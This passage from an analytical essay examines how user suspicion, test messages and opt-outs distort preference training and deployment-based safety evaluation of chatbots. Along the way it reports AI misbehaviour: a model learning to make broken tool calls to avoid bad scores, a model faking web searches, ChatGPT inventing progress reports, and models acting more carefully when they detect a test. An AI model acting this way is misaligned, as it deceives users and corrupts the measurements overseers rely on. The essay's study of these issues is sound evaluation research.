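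The comparison with chatbots is loose, because a message is often clearly safe or unsafe, whereas a preference has no correct answer to check it against. The filter can only detect that a user disagrees with most others. In the earlier example, 20% of users always rejected answer A because its warmth looked manipulative, which lowered its share of the vote from 70% to 56%. Removing those users would restore the 70%. This corrects the score if A is harmless, but if A is manipulative and most people haven't noticed, the filter discards the only accurate complaints and widens A's lead.

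In the DISARM experiment, people who received no warning rated a manipulative chatbot's intentions fairly highly, so users who recognized the manipulation could well have been a minority.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, designed a filter specifically for ChatGPT's side-by-side choices. The company would take the two answers from different models, one of them known to be stronger. A careful user should prefer the stronger model more often than someone who isn't paying attention. If $p$ is the share of all people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, user $j$ chooses it with probability

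$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a random clicker to 1 for a perfect judge. The company estimates $\eta_j$ from the user's past choices. In simulations with 400 users, keeping the most attentive 80% usually improved the trained model. In one case, its win rate against the original rose from 58% to 64%.

Users who reverse their choices would have an attentiveness of −1, which the formula doesn't allow. The filter would probably treat them as random clickers and remove them, which is reasonable. But it would do the same to a careful user who often rejects the stronger model for being more manipulative.

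The method also needs many votes from each person. The simulated users made 50 choices each. Over 50 choices, a careful user who prefers the stronger model 74% of the time, as in one of Cai and Li's tests, would pick it about 37 times. A random clicker would pick it about 25 times, so the two are easy to tell apart. With only five choices, a random clicker has a 19% chance of picking the stronger model at least four times, and the careful user has a 39% chance of picking it fewer than four times. ChatGPT asks for these choices only occasionally, so many users may never make enough of them.

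Another check is whether people give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a stable opinion, especially on questions of values. In data from two existing studies, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This check should identify people who click at random, but not those who consistently reverse their choices or reject warm answers, whose ratings shouldn't be removed if their objection is sincere. The size of the change also suggests that filtering raters can alter what a model learns about harm, whether or not the remaining raters are better judges of it.

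A chatbot company that discarded every conversation in which a user alleged manipulation could create a further problem, since answers that provoked an accusation would never count against the model. Cursor made a similar mistake when it originally discarded examples in which its model Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed the problem by counting the broken calls as failures.

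### Paid panels and weighting

Companies can avoid some of these problems by paying people to rate answers. They can give paid raters instructions, check their work and tell them they are taking part in a test. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answers, so it can't learn to target individual raters the way it targeted the simulated therapy users. It can still learn tricks that work on people in general.

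But paid raters don't have the user's problem, and may want different things from an answer. At Meta, a reward model trained on expert raters' judgments scored the two versions trained to earn heart reactions from users 4% and 16% lower than the baseline on helpfulness. These scores don't show whether the experts or the users were right. Experts may be better at spotting a wrong answer, but only the user knows whether a reply to a personal message was comforting.

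A panel could also represent users who have left, if the company recruits some of them. In the example where 30% of users leave, the company could ask a sample of former users to compare the same answers, give their votes 30% of the total weight, and recover the true figure of 61%. Weighting current users by age or country wouldn't correct the figure if the suspicious people in every group have already left. A panel of former users would still miss those who distrust the company too much to accept its money.

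Asking the remaining users to give reasons for their ratings may be more useful than building a better filter. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests collecting richer feedback than a choice between two answers, including labels that describe the context. A chatbot could offer "this felt manipulative" and "I don't want to take part in tests" as separate responses. The company could have people investigate the first and keep the second out of the reward model, because it is a complaint about the company, not either answer. Some users would still deliberately press the wrong button, but the company would no longer have to guess what other users meant by a thumbs-down.

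## Effects on evaluation with deployment data

Even a company that doesn't train on user ratings depends on its users' behaviour to find out how often its models misbehave. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which estimates this before a new model's release by having the model respond to messages from past conversations. Any test messages users sent or personas they adopted in those conversations affect the estimate, and the estimate leaves out people who kept their conversations out of the company's data.

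### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, along with everything that came earlier in each conversation. Discard whatever came later.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
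4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another model count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and lying about tools. They froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for the earlier models retrospectively.

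The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right in seven (54%). Three of its six misses were about extremist content, where no model failed any of its prompts, so it couldn't predict a change.

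The size of the change was harder to predict. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed.

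The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. All the ChatGPT conversations came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming assistant Codex, other companies' software that connects to OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of the models.

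The comparison in step five can't reveal errors that these gaps cause, because the real conversations have the same gaps. If people who distrust OpenAI opt out, they are missing from both the forecast and the rate OpenAI checks it against. The two rates could match exactly and both be wrong for users as a whole.

### What test messages do to a measured rate

Test messages are in the data on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a model fails in 20 of every 100,000 answers to ordinary messages, but in 400 of every 100,000 answers to test messages, because many of the people sending them are trying to provoke a failure. If a share $t$ of all messages are tests, the company measures

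$$20(1-t) + 400t = 20 + 380t$$

failures per 100,000. These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

| Share of test messages | Measured failures per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 5% | 39 |
| 8% | 50 |

The model is the same in all three rows. A company that compared this month's conversations with last month's could see the rate rise from 39 to 50 and conclude that an update had made the model worse, when the only change was that a news story had prompted more people to test it.

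The failure rate of 39 is correct for everything people sent, but it is nearly double the rate at which the model fails people who needed the answer.

Tests can raise the rate far more than they can lower it. If tests made up 5% of the data and the model recognised and passed every one, the rate would fall only from 20 to 19.

Deployment simulation avoids part of this problem. When a company replays the same conversations with two models, both get the same share of tests, so the share alone can't create a difference between them. But the forecast assumes the share will stay the same. If it rises from 5% to 8% after the release, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 1.3. That is smaller than OpenAI's typical error, so the company would have little reason to look for the cause.

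### Bounding the rate in unseen conversations

Now suppose the company measures 39 failures per 100,000 answers, but can see only 80% of its traffic. The other 20% comes from people who have opted out or use temporary chats. (The real share is unknown, since companies don't publish opt-out rates.) If $u$ is the failure rate in the unseen part, the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 39 + 0.2u$$

If the unseen conversations contain no failures, the overall rate is about 31 per 100,000, which is the lower bound. If they contain nothing but failures, $u$ is 100,000 and the overall rate reaches its upper bound of about 20,031 per 100,000, or one answer in five. More data from the visible 80% would make the estimate of 39 more precise but would barely change either bound.

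The lower bound is somewhat useful because it shows that the problem would remain even if every unseen answer were perfect. The upper bound is useless because it assumes that the model fails every time someone opens a temporary chat. No company would believe that, but the visible data can't rule it out. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) shows this for surveys with nonrespondents. The recorded answers depend only on the response rate and on the rate being measured among respondents, so they contain no information about everyone else.

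To get a narrower range, the company has to assume something about the people it can't see.

| Assumption about unseen answers | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20,031 |
| They fail at most 10 times as often as the others, and at least a tenth as often | 32 | 109 |
| They fail at most 3 times as often, and at least a third as often | 34 | 55 |
| They fail equally often | 39 | 39 |

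A company that reports 39 for all its users has made the assumption in the last row, whether or not it says so. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off economists call the law of decreasing credibility. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains this trade-off and says that researchers with a wide range should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like. *Bounding MrP* (2026), a paper on opinion polls, suggests publishing the range even when the goal is a single figure, because its width shows how much of the answer comes from assumptions.

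Knowing why data are missing can narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) separates people in Malawi who missed an HIV test for reasons unrelated to their HIV status from others who missed it. If a random storage fault accounts for half of the chatbot company's unseen traffic, the company can leave that half out of the calculation, which cuts the unseen share to about 11% and the upper bound to about 11,100 per 100,000. That bound is still far too high to be useful, and the remaining unseen traffic includes everyone who opted out because they were suspicious.

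### When real users look like evaluators

Models can often distinguish a developer's tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. This is a problem because a model that behaves well only in tests would look safer than it is. Deployment simulation should reduce evaluation awareness because it replays messages from real people.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They gave it complete conversations and asked it to classify each as an evaluation or real use. Separately, they searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

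| Source of conversations | Classed as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% |

The simulation looked about as natural to GPT-5.2 as real use did, but the model also classed more than one in twenty real conversations as evaluations. Williams and colleagues examined some of these mistakes and found that they largely involved school assignments or users informally testing what the model could do. The model was arguably right about the informal tests, since someone was testing it, though not its developer. The team doesn't report how many users were doing this or how many of them were suspicious.

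Suspicion could therefore make real traffic look like a test to the model. A user who thinks ChatGPT is hiding something sends it a trick question, and the model detects the trick and answers more carefully than it would answer a sincere question. The company then records good behaviour that ordinary users don't get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a model may also act carelessly because it mistakes its situation for a toy environment. A person with a real emergency could suffer if their message resembled a test.

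This is an inference from separate findings, and nobody has shown that a suspicious user's message changes a deployed model's behaviour in this way. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of some alignment tests, but developers wrote those tests. The low figures for written reasoning are also a reason for doubt. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed real conversations as evaluations about 300 times as often as it brought up an alignment evaluation on its own. It may seldom think about whether it is being tested unless prompted, though a model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

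The 5.38% figure depends heavily on the method. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models judged real programming sessions, and the score was the share of questions they answered with "evaluation". The score averaged 0.41 when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's side and 0.60 when a Gemini model had. The wording of the question mattered even more. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but did so about 90% of the time when asked about its origin. To track how test-like its traffic looks, a company would have to keep the question, the judging model and the assistant model fixed.

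Users' tests also affect research on evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses WildChat conversations as examples of ordinary use. If 5% of them were users' tests, a detector that recognised every test would appear to misclassify that 5%.

Newer models may show more evaluation awareness in replayed tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Evaluation awareness doesn't seem to explain this gap, which was slightly larger (57%) after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness.

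### Evidence that users matter less than technical errors

OpenAI's analysis of its own errors suggests that changes in what users write are not the main source. Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4: the real rate, the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, and the rate from replaying GPT-5.2's. The first two involve the same model and the same kind of traffic, so a gap between them points to technical differences between the replay and the real service. A gap between the last two comes from a change in the conversations.

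Most of the largest errors were technical, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect technical setup, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

The results with WildChat are also reassuring. The team replayed 100,000 of its conversations, mostly two or three years old, with three recent models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out that these chats are very unlike current use: about two-thirds contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Replaying the old chats still produced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. But errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to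 long tasks with tools as for the others.

If conversations this old can give roughly the right rates, a modest rise in test messages probably wouldn't ruin a forecast. But neither result measures suspicion. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 2025 and January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 ones from March 2026. Both samples came months after users discovered ChatGPT's safety router, so if that discovery led to a lasting increase in test messages, the increase would be in both samples and wouldn't appear as a difference between them. People who had opted out by December would be missing from both.

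The errors are also large compared with the effect of the tests. In the earlier example, a 5% share of tests nearly doubled the measured rate, from 20 to 39, but that distortion is still smaller than the average error with WildChat. It could also produce no visible error, because a forecast of 39 would match the measured rate if the real traffic contained the same 5% share of tests.

Another result suggests that traffic may matter more than the breakdown implies. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates weekly and found that a model's rate often varied more while it was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's hidden instructions, and some may have come from users. The team suggests using the most recent conversations to reduce the error this variation causes. That would help after a lasting change in users'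 behaviour, but it could increase the error if a company sampled the week after a scandal.

### Searching for angry users

OpenAI also uses people's reactions to find failures after a release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a language model to look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and kept inventing progress reports while the user waited for hours. Like deployment simulation, the search covers only users who allow OpenAI to use their data.

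A suspicious user can set off this search for good reasons. A user who gets annoyed because ChatGPT is being evasive has pointed the company to a real problem. Anger can also lead the company to a different fault from the one the user had in mind. In another of Sheahan's examples, a user grew frustrated because ChatGPT kept guaranteeing that its prompts would get past a content filter and they kept failing, and the violation was ChatGPT's overconfidence.

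A company that looks for violations in conversations where the user's mood worsens can also pick up suspicion unrelated to the answers. Suppose mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. If a news story about secret testing then worsens the mood in another 100 conversations, 2% of which contain a violation, the rate among conversations with worsening mood falls from 4% to 3%. The company has twice as many conversations to examine but finds only two more violations, so worsening mood has become a weaker sign of a violation.

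The second stage, in which a model reads the conversation and looks for a cause, should filter out many of these false alarms. It is less suited to suspicious users' complaints. If a user accuses ChatGPT of switching models and ChatGPT denies it, only the company's routing records can show which was right. Accusations of manipulation are hard to judge even with the full text. In the DISARM experiment, a language model barely agreed with researchers about which replies were manipulative, so a company could easily dismiss a justified accusation as the product of a bad mood.

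Grouping complaints by topic doesn't separate the causes either. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) grouped features of Reddit posts and found that anger about forced model switching fell into the same cluster as false information, lost conversations and a perceived drop in quality. A user who is angry about a switch may also be angry about the replacement model's mistakes.

OpenAI also builds tests from errors that users report. For GPT-6 Astra, it collected conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, then measured how often Astra repeated the mistake or made a new one. OpenAI warns that the resulting rates don't describe ordinary use. Because it gives the same conversations to each model, a few malicious flags should do little harm. A bigger risk is that distrustful users stop reporting errors, which would leave the test with fewer of the mistakes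 they were good at spotting.

### A/B tests that users notice

An A/B test assumes that the two groups differ only in which version they have. This stops being true if people in only one group know or suspect that they are in an experiment.

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with the current version, A. Among users of the new version, B, 64% of those who don't notice anything are satisfied, but only 40% of those who do. If 20% notice, B's overall figure is

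$$0.8 \times 64\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 59.2\%$$

and B narrowly loses. If fewer than one in six had noticed, it would have won.

The company might try to fix this by removing the people who noticed, which leaves B with 64% against A's 60%. That comparison is also unfair, because group A still contains the kind of people who would have noticed if they had been given B, and they may be attentive users who are hard to please. If 44% of them are satisfied with version A, and 64% of everyone else is, group A's average is 60%. In that case, version B made no difference to the people who didn't notice, and its four-point lead comes entirely from removing these users from only one group.

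Whether the company should count users' anger in the result depends on what they are angry about. If they dislike the experiment, their anger may fade once everyone has the new version, so the test makes B look worse than it would after a full release. If they dislike the change, the result should include their anger. The developer with the 40-line plans in Claude Code seems to have been bothered by both. The test groups can also affect each other. That developer's post reached people who had the normal version, and some of them may have become suspicious and started testing Claude themselves.

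The company could check a test for this problem by asking a random sample from both groups whether they have noticed any recent change. If 20% say yes in the group that received the change and 5% in the group that didn't, the 5% are probably mistaken, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants who remembered a label that didn't exist. The 15-point gap roughly measures how many people noticed a real change.

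### Checks on the data

The simplest check is to report separate failure rates for test messages and ordinary ones. The classifier that sorts them doesn't have to be very accurate to help. In the example with 5% tests, a classifier that catches 80% of the tests and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages would leave a failure rate of about 24 per 100,000 among unflagged messages, compared with the original 39 and the true 20.

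Deployment simulation suits this because the classifier can label the user's messages before the new model answers. If the classifier were also given the answers, it might learn to label anything that went wrong as a test. The company should also set its definition of a test in advance, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts, and publish both rates. Otherwise it could dismiss embarrassing failures by deciding afterwards that the user wasn't serious. A failure that a tester provokes can still be a real fault that would hurt someone else.

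The weak point is the classifier's accuracy, which is hard to measure. Some messages are easy to recognise. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) has a category for questions about the model itself, which would include questions about which version the user is talking to. But an invented story about losing a job would be put in the same category as true ones.

A short survey after the chat could ask people whether they wrote any of it to test the system and whether they thought the company was testing them. The company could then check how many of the self-declared testers its classifier had caught. Because the survey might make people suspicious, the company should exclude their later conversations from its measurements. Some distrustful users won't answer honestly, so the survey is more likely to underestimate the share of tests than to overestimate it.

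Announcing experiments would deal with the problem of only one group noticing a test. If the company tells both groups that a test is under way, without saying who has which version, both have the same reason to be suspicious. Users could still recognize the new version if the change were obvious, and the announcement might lead both groups to send more test messages. The company could measure the announcement's effect by also choosing at random who sees it. With the resulting four groups, it could check whether version B's advantage is the same with and without an announcement. Users who don't see the announcement would still be in a hidden experiment, which limits how much this approach can rebuild trust.

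None of these checks covers people who have opted out. The company or an outside researcher would have to ask them for permission to study a sample of their conversations. Two studies show that people will agree to something similar. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users recruited through a survey platform shared their ChatGPT histories, including the answers they had rated, and filled in a questionnaire. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

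The larger collection would be big enough to measure a fairly rare failure. If 39 in every 100,000 answers fail and one answer is counted per conversation, it should contain about 79 failures. Chance alone would put the estimate between 30 and 48 per 100,000, or in a wider range if a few people account for many of the failures. A sample of 300 people with 100 conversations each should contain only about 12 failures, too few to show whether opted-out users get worse answers unless the difference is large.

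Opted-out users who volunteered their conversations would still be the more trusting ones. If people responsible for a quarter of the unseen traffic volunteered, the unseen share would fall from 20% to 15%, and the worst case would fall with it. The sample would be most useful for testing the assumption, in the table of bounds, that the unseen failure rate is within a factor of three of the observed one. If the volunteers' failure rate was close to everyone else's, that assumption would be easier to believe about the remaining people. If it was twice as high, the company would have reason to worry about those who refused. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public collections of volunteered conversations against their private data, and an opted-out group could be part of that check. Temporary chats would probably remain a gap, since users can't donate deleted conversations.
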